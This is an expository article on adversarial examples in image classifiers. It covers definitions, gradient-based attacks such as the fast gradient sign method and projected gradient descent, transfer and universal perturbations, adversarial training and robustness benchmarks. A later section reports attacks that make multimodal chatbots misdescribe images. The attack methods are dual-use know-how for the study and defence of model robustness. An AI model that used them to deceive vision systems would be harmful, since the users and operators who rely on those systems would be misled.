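# Adversarial examples and whether deep networks represent the structure of their inputs

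## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning system err, without changing the correct answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list. A deep neural network can label ordinary photographs very accurately, yet label a panda a gibbon with near certainty after a change to the picture too faint for anyone to see. Security researchers study such errors because an attacker could exploit them. The errors also raise the more basic question of what a network that labels pandas correctly has learned about pandas.

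### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 grey pixels, so it is a list of 784 numbers. A colour photograph has three numbers for each pixel. Image files usually store each number as a whole number from 0 to 255, which takes 8 bits, and researchers often rescale them to between 0 and 1.

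The network passes this list through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, then adds up the products and a constant. In a very common design, the unit outputs this total, or zero if the total is negative. A whole layer then computes max(0, Wx + b), where x is the incoming list, W the table of weights and b the constants. Replacing negative totals with zero lets the network compute far more complicated functions of the pixels than a single weighted sum, which is all that any stack of layers could compute otherwise.

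The last layer produces one score for each label. To turn the scores into probabilities, the network raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, a step known as softmax. If the scores are 2 for panda, 1 for gibbon and 0 for ostrich, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The network's label is then "panda", and its confidence, the probability it assigns to the chosen label, is 67%. If only the gibbon score changes, from 1 to 4, the probability of gibbon rises to 87% and that of panda falls to 12%, although the panda score is the same. Confidence depends on the differences between scores, and the probabilities of the listed labels always add up to 100%, whatever the picture shows.

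Training sets the weights. A loss function measures how wrong the output is on a labelled image. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label, so a probability of 67% gives a loss of 0.4 and 12% gives 2.1. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss would change if each weight changed. Training software moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with the next images. ImageNet, the collection used in many of the experiments below, has 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The labels don't specify which properties make something a panda, so training can produce a network that uses any property that lowers the loss on the training images.

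### Ostriches and a gibbon

An adversarial example is an image changed so slightly that its label should stay the same, but which a network now labels wrongly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave such images this name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For a given image and a chosen wrong label, they searched for the smallest change that would make the network give that label while keeping every pixel within its range. They found a tiny one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. They made AlexNet, an influential ImageNet classifier, label randomly chosen photographs as ostriches with an average distortion of 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in an image file. These results contradicted the common assumption that a good classifier will still label an image correctly after a very small change.

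The same experiments showed that an adversarial example made for one network can also fool another, which is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training digits into two halves and trained a network on each. Perturbations made for one network fooled the other on only 5.9% of digits, but on 43% after the researchers enlarged them to a distortion of 0.1. Random noise of that size caused errors on under 3%. The two networks shared no training images, so the weakness could not be just an accident of one network's weights.

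The panda example came a year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). It used GoogLeNet, a competition-winning network that had the right label among its top five guesses 94% of the time, according to Codewords' *Neural networks are magical*. GoogLeNet labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered one "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints the picture and these figures.

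Goodfellow and his co-workers raised or lowered each input number by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion. According to Goodfellow's *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, they altered the finer 32-bit numbers that the network takes as input, and the change was too small to affect the 8-bit picture used for publication. The printed panda and the printed "gibbon" are therefore the same image.

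### The definition and its norms

Write f for the classifier, x for an image that f labels correctly, and y for the right label. The altered image x' = x + δ is an adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: the perturbation δ stays within the perturbation budget ε;
- f(x') ≠ y: the network's label changes;
- the right label for x' is still y.

The bars around δ stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change as a single number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any number in the list. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In an image of four grey pixels, raising every pixel by 0.02 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.02 and an L2 norm of √(4 × 0.0004) = 0.04. Raising only one pixel, by 0.04, gives the same L2 norm but twice the L-infinity norm. An L2 budget of 0.04 would therefore allow both changes, while an L-infinity budget of 0.02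 would allow only the first.

The two norms differ more on larger images. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 numbers. Changing every one of them by 0.007, as in the panda example, gives an L2 norm of about 3.1, whereas turning one pixel from black to white gives about 1.7. Norms are simple to compute, but they do not measure how visible a change is to people. Here, the invisible change has a larger L2 norm than the plainly visible dot.

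### Who decides the right label

A computer can easily check the size of δ and the network's label. It is harder to check whether the right label has stayed the same, which matters because a network that changes its label when the right label changes has made no error. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) represents the right label as the answer of an "oracle". In practice the oracle is a group of people, who may also put an image in a "garbage class" if it shows nothing they can name. The usual working definition leaves out the oracle and assumes that any change within the budget preserves the right label.

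That assumption can fail badly. Tramèr and colleagues took an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch and replaced the bird with a pineapple, a change with an L2 norm of 19. Random noise with the same norm left the goldfinch clearly visible. A limit on the L2 norm therefore can't allow the noise while excluding the pineapple. A better distance measure is hard to find. If it placed every image closer to the other members of its class than to any image outside it, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every image correctly, since each new image could take the label of the nearest example. Building such a measure is therefore as hard as solving the classification task, as Tramèr and colleagues prove in a lemma.

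On small images, the budgets that researchers ordinarily use can change an image enough that its original label no longer fits. The standard L-infinity budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained a network that still labelled 74% of attacked images correctly, a record at the time. They then showed people images that had fooled the network, and they estimate that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of attacked images. The human study was small, so the figure is rough. If it is close to right, people would not have given the "correct" label either for over a third of the images counted as the network's errors.

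The right label for an image should depend on how people read it, not on what stood in front of the camera. Otherwise the picture of the pineapple would still count as a picture of a goldfinch. "Error" here therefore means departure from the way people read images. Nobody can tell the two versions of the panda apart by looking, so people must give both the same label. With larger perturbation budgets, how people label each image has to be checked individually.

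### Cases at the edge

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found no consistent definition in the literature and adopted a broad one that covers any input an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. Such an attacker may not need to keep the changes small. For example, someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the video as heavily as they like, as long as the copyright filter misses it and viewers can still follow the fight. The narrow definition is instead useful for finding out what a network responds to, and cases that only just meet or fail it show what each of its conditions contributes.

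| Case | Small change to a correctly labelled input? | Does the network's label change? | Does the right label stay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial example | yes | yes | yes |
| Random noise of equal size | yes | rarely | yes |
| Ordinary test error | no change at all | – | – |
| Meaningless image | no | – | there is none |
| Printed patch | no, the change is large and visible | yes | yes, if the label names the original object |
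| Unaltered photograph that fools networks | no change at all | – | – |
| Invariance-based example | sometimes | no | no |

Random noise is the best control for adversarial perturbations. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% with adversarial distortions of about 0.06. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, some sixteen times as large, made the digits hardly readable but still left accuracy at 51%. The size of a perturbation therefore explains very little by itself, and its effect depends on which pixels it brightens and which it darkens.

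Ordinary test errors are common by comparison. The copy of AlexNet that several researchers used gets its top label wrong on 42.6% of ImageNet test photographs, and many of these mistakes, such as confusing two breeds of terrier, are unsurprising. An adversarial example is puzzling because, unlike an ordinary error, it is paired with a nearly identical image that the network labels correctly, and the difference between the two should not affect the label.

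A meaningless image has no correct label to compare with the network's answer. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved such images with a program that stored the best image so far for each class. It repeatedly mutated a stored image at random and replaced the best image for any class in which the network gave the mutant higher confidence. For digits, fewer than 50 generations produced static that the network labelled as a numeral with 99.99% confidence. ImageNet was harder. When the program mutated individual pixels, median confidence reached only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes ended up with an image above 99%. With an encoding that favours symmetry and repetition, the median was 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about as high as for natural photographs.

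The closed list of labels partly explains this, because the network has to give some answer, even to static. It does not explain the confidence, since the network could have spread its probabilities evenly. Nguyen and colleagues found that the successful pictures often contained fragments of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball or a grid of buttons for a remote control. Many pictures repeated one fragment many times, and removing some copies often lowered the confidence, if only a little. They inferred that networks tend to learn low- and middle-level features rather than the global structure of objects, because a picture with many pairs of fox ears ought to look less like a fox than a picture with one. This evidence is suggestive, but the images were unlike anything in the training set, so the loss had never penalised wrong answers to such images.

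A printed adversarial patch does not have to be a small change to the image. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana on a table, which the network VGG16 labelled "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker beside it, the label became "toaster" with 99% confidence. A picture of a real toaster, inserted at the same sizes, was much less effective. Brown and colleagues argue that a photograph may show several things but training counts only one label as true, so the network learns to pick out the most salient item, and the sticker is more salient to it than any real object. They expected a system that labels every object in view to call the sticker a toaster without changing its labels for the other objects. If so, we can infer little from the changed label about whether the network still detected the banana, because its output has room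 for only one label.

Some photographs fool networks without any alteration. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded images from public websites, deleted every one that ResNet-50, a standard network, labelled correctly, and picked clear pictures by hand from the rest. They kept 80 of 81,413 dragonfly images. DenseNet-121, a network with a different design, scored about 2% on the final set of 7,500 images, whereas ordinary classifiers score 90% or more on usual photographs of the same classes. The researchers estimated human accuracy at roughly 90%. The selection guaranteed that ResNet-50 would fail on these pictures, but not that other networks would. The background often seems to cause the error, as when a hummingbird feeder leads a network to choose the label "hummingbird". These errors involve visible properties of whole scenes. The panda example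 is odder because the network correctly labels a near-identical image, which these photographs lack.

### When the content changes and the label does not

All the cases so far involve a wrong answer to a picture that is new or altered. A network can also fail in the opposite way, by giving the same output when the content of the picture changes. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built a network that discards no information, so one can run it backwards from its final numbers to the exact image that produced them. Some of these numbers are the label scores, and the rest do not affect the classification. Jacobsen and colleagues combined the scores from one image with the unused numbers from a second, ran the network backwards, and got a picture that looked like the second image but received exactly the same 1,000 probabilities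 as the first. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to the 28.7% of the widely used VGG19. A gradient search produced approximately the same effect in a conventional network.

Adversarial examples show that a classifier is too sensitive to changes that do not matter, and these invariance-based examples show that it responds too little to changes that do. They also show that a network's internal state can carry far more information than its output uses. The numbers that determined the picture's appearance were inside the network in full detail, but the label did not depend on them.

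Reducing a network's excessive sensitivity to small perturbations can make it ignore more changes that alter the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits by hand, within an L-infinity budget of 0.4, so that people would read a different numeral, and succeeded for 88% of the digits. They then tested a network with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of test digits, no change within that budget could alter its original label. It agreed with the human readers on 12% of the hand-altered digits. The proof was sound, but it guaranteed a constant label in a region where the correct label changed. Networks trained to resist perturbations also agreed with people less often than an undefended network did. On digits altered within a budget of 0.3, the undefended network agreed with people on 33% and a standard defended one on none. Jacobsen (2019) concludes in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance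 caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that "adversarial example" names a series of limitations, some of which may still be undiscovered.

### The same computation as an explanation

Suppose a bank's software turns down a loan and the applicant asks why. One possible answer is that the applicant's income was £30,000, and that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed using such counterfactual explanations to account for automated decisions without opening up the system that makes them. To find one, a program searches for the input x' that is closest to the original input x and receives a different decision. Browne and Swift (2020) point out in *Semantics and explanation* that the same search yields adversarial examples. People take an adversarial example as proof that something is wrong with the network, even though they accept a counterfactual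 explanation as a reason for the decision.

Wachter and colleagues had noticed the likeness and offered two replies. They held that work on adversarial examples uses unsuitable distances, which spread a change thinly over thousands of inputs, where a good explanation would name a few. Browne and Swift answer that some attacks alter only a single pixel and still explain nothing. Wachter and colleagues also held that adversarial images lie outside the space of real images and so do not describe a possible world. Browne and Swift reply that people can print such images, photograph them with a cheap camera and still fool a classifier. They attribute the difference between an explanation and an adversarial example to meaning, since people can understand and argue about income but not the redness of one pixel. They suggest that a counterfactual about a photograph might explain something if one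 could state it in terms of hidden units with known meanings, such as a unit that responds to hubcaps and would have had to be more active for the label "car".

This seems right as far as it goes, but the formal identity is less complete than Browne and Swift claim. Their shared formula covers the distance and the change of output, but doesn't specify the right answer. A raise of £15,000 is a fair reason to decide differently, so nobody calls the second decision a mistake. An adversarial perturbation is by definition a change that gives no such reason. The search is the same in both settings, and people distinguish the results by judging whether the difference between x and x' ought to count. They can judge this for incomes because they know what an income is, and for the panda because they can see that it is still there.

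### Input structure

A person looking at a photograph of a panda sees the input structure, which consists of the objects in the scene, their parts and the relations among them. The photograph shows an animal with round ears on top of its head and dark patches around its eyes. Local pixel statistics, such as how often dark pixels border light ones or which fine textures recur, are simpler facts about the same image. A classifier could use either to label ordinary photographs "panda", and training rewards both equally. Goodfellow and colleagues took their results to suggest that classifiers "are not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the labels. They compared the classifiers to a Potemkin village, a façade, because they work well only on naturally occurring data.

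An error of this kind does not by itself settle whether the network represented the panda, that is, whether any of its internal states ever stood for the animal in the picture. The network picks a label by comparing scores, so the gibbon score can overtake the panda score even if the panda score has not fallen. A network can also hold a great deal of information about an image that does not affect its label. The wrong answer is consistent with a network whose internal states tracked the animal, its ears and its eyes until a later step went wrong, and also with a network that only ever registered textures.

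## How a tiny change produces a confident error

During training, software uses the gradient of the loss to change the network's weights while the images stay fixed. To make an adversarial example, an attacker instead keeps the weights fixed, computes how fast the loss changes with each pixel value, and alters the image to raise the loss. Most attacks on image classifiers are versions of this method.

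### One step along the gradient

The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues used to make the panda example. Write L(θ, x, y) for the loss of a network with weights θ on an image x with the right label y, and ∇ₓL for the list of rates at which the loss changes as each input number changes. The altered image is

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

A program runs the image through the network, then works backwards through the layers to get the gradient of the loss. It raises each input number by ε if its gradient entry is positive and lowers it by ε if the entry is negative. If the gradient for three inputs is (0.5, −0.1, 0.02) and ε is 0.01, the changes are +0.01, −0.01 and +0.01, and the loss rises by about 0.01 × 0.62 = 0.0062. An L-infinity budget lets every number move by ε regardless of the others, so the best choice is to move them all the full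 distance, whatever the size of their gradient entries. Under an L2 budget, the best small change is proportional to the gradient.

Goodfellow and colleagues applied this single step to MNIST, changing each pixel by at most 0.25, which left the digits easy for people to read. One network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered test images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A much simpler classifier, with only one layer of weights, mislabelled 99.9%, with an average confidence of 79.3%.

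### How 150,528 small changes add up

A linear scorer shows why such a crude step can have such a large effect. It multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it takes colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, which have 150,528 input numbers, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The total, s, is the "gibbon" score minus the "panda" score, so with two labels softmax gives gibbon a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). For one picture of a panda, s is −2 and the probability of gibbon is 12%.

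If we raise every input with a positive weight by 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, and lower every input with a negative weight by the same amount, each change adds 0.01/255, or about 0.00004, to the score. Together, the 150,528 changes add 5.9, which brings the score to 3.9 and the probability of gibbon to 98%.

If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, most of the changes cancel. The sum of n random +1s and −1s is typically about √n in size, and √150,528 is about 388. The score therefore moves by about 388 × 0.00004 = 0.015, and the probability stays at 12%. The chosen perturbation has n/√n = √n = 388 times the effect of the random one, although both change every input by the same amount. To move the score as far, random noise would have to change each input by 388/255, which is more than the range from black to white.

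If the weights on n inputs have an average size of m, the worst perturbation shifts the score by εmn. The shift grows with n, even though the perturbation's L-infinity norm stays at ε. Training on random noise failed as a defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with each pixel randomly raised or lowered by ε, and the fast gradient sign method still fooled it on 86.2% of images, with 97.3% confidence. Random changes tend to cancel out and hardly move the scores, so training on them does little to correct the weights.

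### Where the confidence comes from

With softmax, every unit added to the gap between two scores multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. A shift of 5.9 multiplies them by about 366, which turns odds of 7 to 1 against gibbon into odds of about 50 to 1 in favor. A shift of 2, a third of what the budget allows, would have made the two labels about equally likely, and the remaining two thirds raised the network's confidence in the wrong label.

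Softmax gives 98% for a gap of 3.9 whether the gap came from a gibbon's face or from 150,528 tiny changes, so high confidence doesn't show that the image resembles the gibbons in the training set. Training also encourages large gaps, because the loss keeps falling as the right label's lead grows. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that standard networks often give at least 95% confidence to CIFAR-10 test images that they label correctly. Networks trained to resist attacks give 60–70%.

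Over small distances, a deep network behaves like a single weighted sum. A unit that computes max(0, Wx + b) is exactly linear as long as Wx + b does not cross zero. If the change to the image is small enough, no unit crosses zero, and each score is a weighted sum of the pixels, with the gradient as its weights. These weights differ from image to image, so an attacker normally computes a new perturbation for each one.

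Depth can make the effective weights large. If a layer doubles the size of a change that points in a certain direction, ten such layers can enlarge it up to 1,024 times. A change grows that much only if it leaves each layer pointing in a direction that the next layer also doubles. Random noise spreads over all directions, so little of it grows this way. Changes that follow the gradient do grow, because the gradient is computed through all the layers together.

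### Many smaller steps

The gradient describes the network only near the point where it was computed. After a large step, units have switched on or off and the best direction may be different. Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking several small steps and computing a new gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))).

Here α is the size of a step, and the projection, Π, moves any number that has left the budget back to the budget's nearest edge. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a pixel that began at 100 must stay between 92 and 108. If a step takes it to 109, the projection returns it to 108. The search usually starts from a random point within the budget. The method's name includes "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. To get a particular wrong label, an attacker lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the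 loss for the right one.

Such a search could get stuck on a poor solution. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested this by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. For any one image, the searches ended at widely separated points but reached very similar losses, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Taking more steps did strengthen the attack, though. A CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist attacks labelled 56.1% of images correctly against the single-step method, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty.

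### Is linearity the cause?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that they lie in rare pockets of image space, created because networks are so nonlinear. Designers choose nearly linear units because they are easier to train, and an attack derived from a linear approximation reliably fools the resulting networks and needs little computation. The linear account also explains why one-layer classifiers are vulnerable, even though they have no complicated nonlinear structure.

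Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, replied that linearity is not sufficient to explain adversarial examples. They pointed out that the score also grows with the number of inputs, so the ratio of the perturbation's effect to the score stays constant as long as the weights and pixels keep the same distribution. To test this, they trained two linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s, one on the usual 28 × 28 images and one on versions enlarged to 200 × 200, which have more than 50 times as many pixels. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. This is about the same change per pixel, so the extra inputs had not made the classifier easier to fool.

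The worked example shows that this disagreement depends on how well the classifier's weights match the picture. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the picture, and pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the contributions to the score mostly cancel, and the score is typically about 2 in size. Such a score grows only with √n, while the perturbation's effect grows with n and soon exceeds it. If the weights instead match a pattern that fills the whole image, as they do for an enlarged digit, the score also grows with n. A large number of inputs is therefore dangerous only when the weights match the picture poorly.

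Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classification problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of each image was noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier gave the left half weights near zero and the right half equal weights. Moving an image to the boundary between the classes turned its right half grey, which people would also place between black and white.

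Tanay and Griffin's explanation is that the boundary between classes can tilt until it lies very close to the data. Suppose an image has only two numbers. The first is 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and the second always stays between −0.001 and 0.001. A classifier that uses the sign of the first number makes no errors, and fooling it takes a change of 1. A classifier that uses the sign of (first number + 100 × second number) makes no errors either, because the second term never exceeds 0.1, but changing the second number by about 0.01 is enough to fool it. Measuring accuracy on ordinary images wouldn't reveal this difference. In Tanay and Griffin's experiments with linear classifiers, the boundary tilted when the penalty on large weights was weak but not when it was strong.

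The objection refutes the claim that linearity is enough, but the arithmetic of the worked example still holds. A tiny change can move a score a long way because many small effects add up. This doesn't explain why training gives networks large effective weights in directions that people do not notice. Tilting is one possible explanation.

### One perturbation for many images and networks

A perturbation made for one network can also fool another, which would be unlikely if each network had its own arbitrary tilt. Szegedy and colleagues had found this transfer on small images of digits, and it also occurs between large networks trained on photographs. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that examples designed to cause any error transfer easily. Examples designed to produce a particular wrong label almost never produced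 that label in a second network until the researchers optimised them against several networks at once. Different networks are thus more likely to fail on the same example than to give it the same wrong label. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reported that examples made with the multi-step methods of the time also transferred somewhat less well than those made with the single-step method.

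A single perturbation can even work on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such perturbations from 10,000 ImageNet training photographs. Their program went through the photographs one at a time, updating a single perturbation. Whenever this perturbation failed to change a photograph's label, the program added the smallest extra change that would do so, then limited the total change to 10 of the 255 steps per input number. The researchers then tested the finished perturbation on 50,000 photographs that they hadn't used to build it, and on other networks.

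| Network for which the perturbation was made | Labels changed on that network | Labels changed on five other networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |

These figures include label changes on photographs that the network had already mislabelled, so they somewhat overstate the number of new errors. Transfer rates are highest between networks of similar design, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19, but even the lowest is 39%. A perturbation built from only 500 photographs, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels.

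The network gave most of the altered photographs one of a few "dominant" labels, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these labels occupy large regions of image space. Shuffling the training photographs produced a different perturbation each time, nearly at right angles to the others, so more than one such perturbation exists. Still, a perturbation that works on thousands of unrelated pictures must depend on something more general about the network than its behaviour around one photograph. Researchers have proposed that separately trained networks learn the same features, or that their stored features interfere in the same ways.

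### Training on the worst case

The most widely used defence is adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples with their right labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E stands for the average over images and their labels. The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the perturbation that does the most damage to the current network. The outer minimum is training, which looks for the weights that make this worst damage as small as possible. In practice, a program attacks each batch of images with projected gradient descent, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, and then attacks the next batch using the new weights. A theorem by Danskin shows that for smooth functions such an adjustment does lower the worst-case loss. Networks built from max(0, ·)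 units do not strictly meet its conditions, but the loss fell steadily in the experiments all the same.

The attack used in training has to be strong. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on single-step examples, and its error rate against that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although it still made its remaining errors with 81.4% confidence. Examples made for the original network fooled the new one slightly more often, on 19.6% of images, which suggests that the single step was no longer finding the worst change. Mądry and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks trained on single-step examples with a budget of 8/255 had no resistance to projected gradient descent, a stronger attack. The network also has to be large, because the small ones they trained against this attack gave every image the same label.

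Adversarial training makes a network more resistant to attack but less accurate on unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 95.2% on unaltered images after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network scored 45.8% under the twenty-step attack. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that running a ten-step attack on every batch multiplies the computation in each round of training by about nine.

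### How robust the best networks are

A network's measured robustness depends on the attacks used to test it. The public leaderboard RobustBench therefore tests every network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, some of which use the network's gradients and some only its outputs. The resulting robust accuracy is an upper bound, as Salvatore and colleagues note, because a stronger attack that nobody has found yet might lower it.

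*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained networks on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The leaders as of July 2026 are listed below, where CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Images | Budget | Leader's robust accuracy | Leader's ordinary accuracy | Best ordinary network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
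| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The newest entry on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better networks may exist outside it. The last column also exaggerates how much robustness lowers scores, because the best ordinary networks have different designs from the robust ones. On ImageNet, robust networks scored on average 8.5 points below ordinary networks of the same basic design, which is about half their average gap to the best ordinary network.

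Some of this progress came from larger networks and more data. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas that predict robustness from the size of the network, the number of training images and the quality of synthetic images. They used the formulas to choose an efficient setup, then trained a network on 500 million samples, roughly seven in eight of them synthetic. That network set their record of 74%, a gain of about 3 points, and the current CIFAR-10 leader has the same basic design. The formulas also predict that robustness will level off near 90%, however much computing is used for training. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024.

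The ceiling of 90% is close to the human accuracy implied by their small study of attacked images. Three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 images that had fooled the network, and the researchers assumed that people would get all the others right. The labellers judged 727 images invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted. The attack had made 39% of the invalid images look clearly like another class, and most of the labellers made the same mistake as the network. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%, so faulty test images explain only part of the shortfall. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues still judged networks "nowhere near as robust as human vision".

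### Models that describe images in words

Chatbots that accept pictures usually contain a vision encoder, a network that turns the image into lists of numbers for a language model to use. These chatbots are also vulnerable, and because they can answer in free text, a closed list of labels can't explain their errors. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) altered pictures so that GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 described something other than what the pictures showed. The highest success rate was 97%, and the developers have since released newer models. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that simply transferring attacks from open models works less well on closed commercial ones.

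Open models vary widely in how easily an attacker can make them give a chosen wrong description. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports that such attacks succeeded more than 45% of the time on Granite-Vision with larger budgets, but only about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision. Phi-3.5-Vision may be robust, or the attack may suit it badly. Imposing a particular description is also harder than causing just any error.

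Much of the weakness seems to lie in the vision encoder. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) studied LLaVA, an open system. Its standard encoder, CLIP, was trained to match images with captions. Under strong attack, the standard system's performance fell to near zero. Adversarial training of the whole system made it worse on both ordinary and attacked images, unless the researchers first replaced CLIP with an encoder that had already undergone large-scale adversarial training. Randomly altering the input image also restored much of the standard system's performance, to about the level of the robust systems, but only against attackers who did not know about the alterations.

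## Whether high-dimensional geometry makes the errors unavoidable

Deep networks have remained vulnerable to small perturbations despite new designs, larger sizes and more than a decade of defences. One possible reason is that no classifier could avoid this vulnerability. On this view, adversarial examples arise because every classifier makes some errors and images have a very large number of dimensions. In such a high-dimensional space, nearly every image lies close to some error, wherever the errors are. Adversarial examples would then be little evidence of what a network represents. Even a classifier that recognised pandas by their ears and eye patches would have adversarial examples if it occasionally made a mistake.

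### Concentration of measure

The argument relies on concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional spaces. In such a space, any region that holds a sizable fraction of the points lies close to nearly all the other points.

Spheres are the simplest example. On a globe of radius 1, only 0.5% of the surface lies within 0.005 of the plane through the equator. On a sphere of radius 1 in 150,528 dimensions, one for each value in a 224 × 224 colour image, 95% of the surface lies that close to the equatorial plane. The squares of a point's coordinates must add up to 1, so when there are 150,528 coordinates, each one, including the height above the equator, is typically only about 1/388 in size.

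Almost every point on the sphere is therefore within a very short distance of the southern half. The isoperimetric inequality extends this to every region that covers half the surface, however irregular its shape. Of all such regions, a hemisphere gains the least area when we add every point within a given distance of it.

### Errors in random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, applied this geometry to noisy copies of a single photograph. Suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, the network mislabels 1% of the copies, and the boundary of the error region is flat. A copy then crosses the boundary only if the noise moves it far enough straight towards it. The distance moved in that direction is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and exceeds 2.33σ in 1% of cases, so the boundary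 must be 2.33σ from the photograph.

A typical noisy copy is much further away, because its distance combines the changes in all n dimensions. This distance is σ√n, or 388σ for 150,528 dimensions, which is 167 times the distance to the nearest error. In three dimensions, a typical copy would be 1.7σ away, closer than the nearest error.

If the boundary is curved, the original photograph can be much farther from the nearest error. For example, if the errors were all the points outside a huge sphere centred on the photograph, the nearest one could be almost 390σ away and the network would still mislabel 1% of the noisy copies. For errors of any shape, the theorem guarantees that at least half of the noisy copies lie within 2.33σ of an error, but it doesn't guarantee this for the original photograph.

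Ford and colleagues then measured real networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced 1% errors and used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. For most images, the nearest error they found was about as far away as it would be if the boundary were flat. One network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle", and these copies were typically at a distance of 31.4 from the original. With a flat boundary, the nearest such error would be at 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. Adversarial training and training on noise each improved robustness to both noise and small perturbations, but one adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations without becoming more accurate in noise.

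Given how often networks misclassify noisy images, adversarial examples are about as close to the original images as one should expect. The errors on noisy images still need an explanation, since people recognize many of these images easily.

### Two concentric spheres

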